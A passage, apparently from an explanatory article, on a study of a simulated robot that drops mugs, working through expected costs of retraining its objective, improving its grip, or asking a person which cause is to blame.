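|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 30 | 82% |
| 100 | 91% |

However large C becomes, the threshold never rises above 94%, because the person is sometimes wrong too.

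Pathak and Krishna use one cost for all wrong repairs, and suggest that a later version could use a separate cost for each combination of cause and repair. Separate costs would affect the choice of repair for the dropped mug. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the objective is wrong and a 40% chance that the grip is weak. Suppose also that either repair has a cost of 1 if it is correct, but that retraining a sound objective adds 50 and improving a sound grip adds 10. The expected cost is then 1 + 0.4 × 50 = 21 for retraining and 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 for improving the grip. Asking someone as reliable as the person in the study has an expected cost of about 6.2.

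So asking is the best option, but if nobody is available, the engineer should try changing the grip first, even though it is the less likely cause. With these costs, retraining first makes sense only if the chance of a wrong objective is above 83%. After changing the grip, the engineer would have to judge it by whether mugs reach the rack, because a better grip would also reduce drops back into the sink if the robot's objective were to empty the sink.

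These consequences are all assumed, and the study used a simulated robot. On a real robot, undoing a mistaken retraining may be easy if someone saved the old policy and notices the problem quickly. It is much harder if the robot has kept learning from people's pushes, because restoring the old policy would also erase whatever it has correctly learned since.
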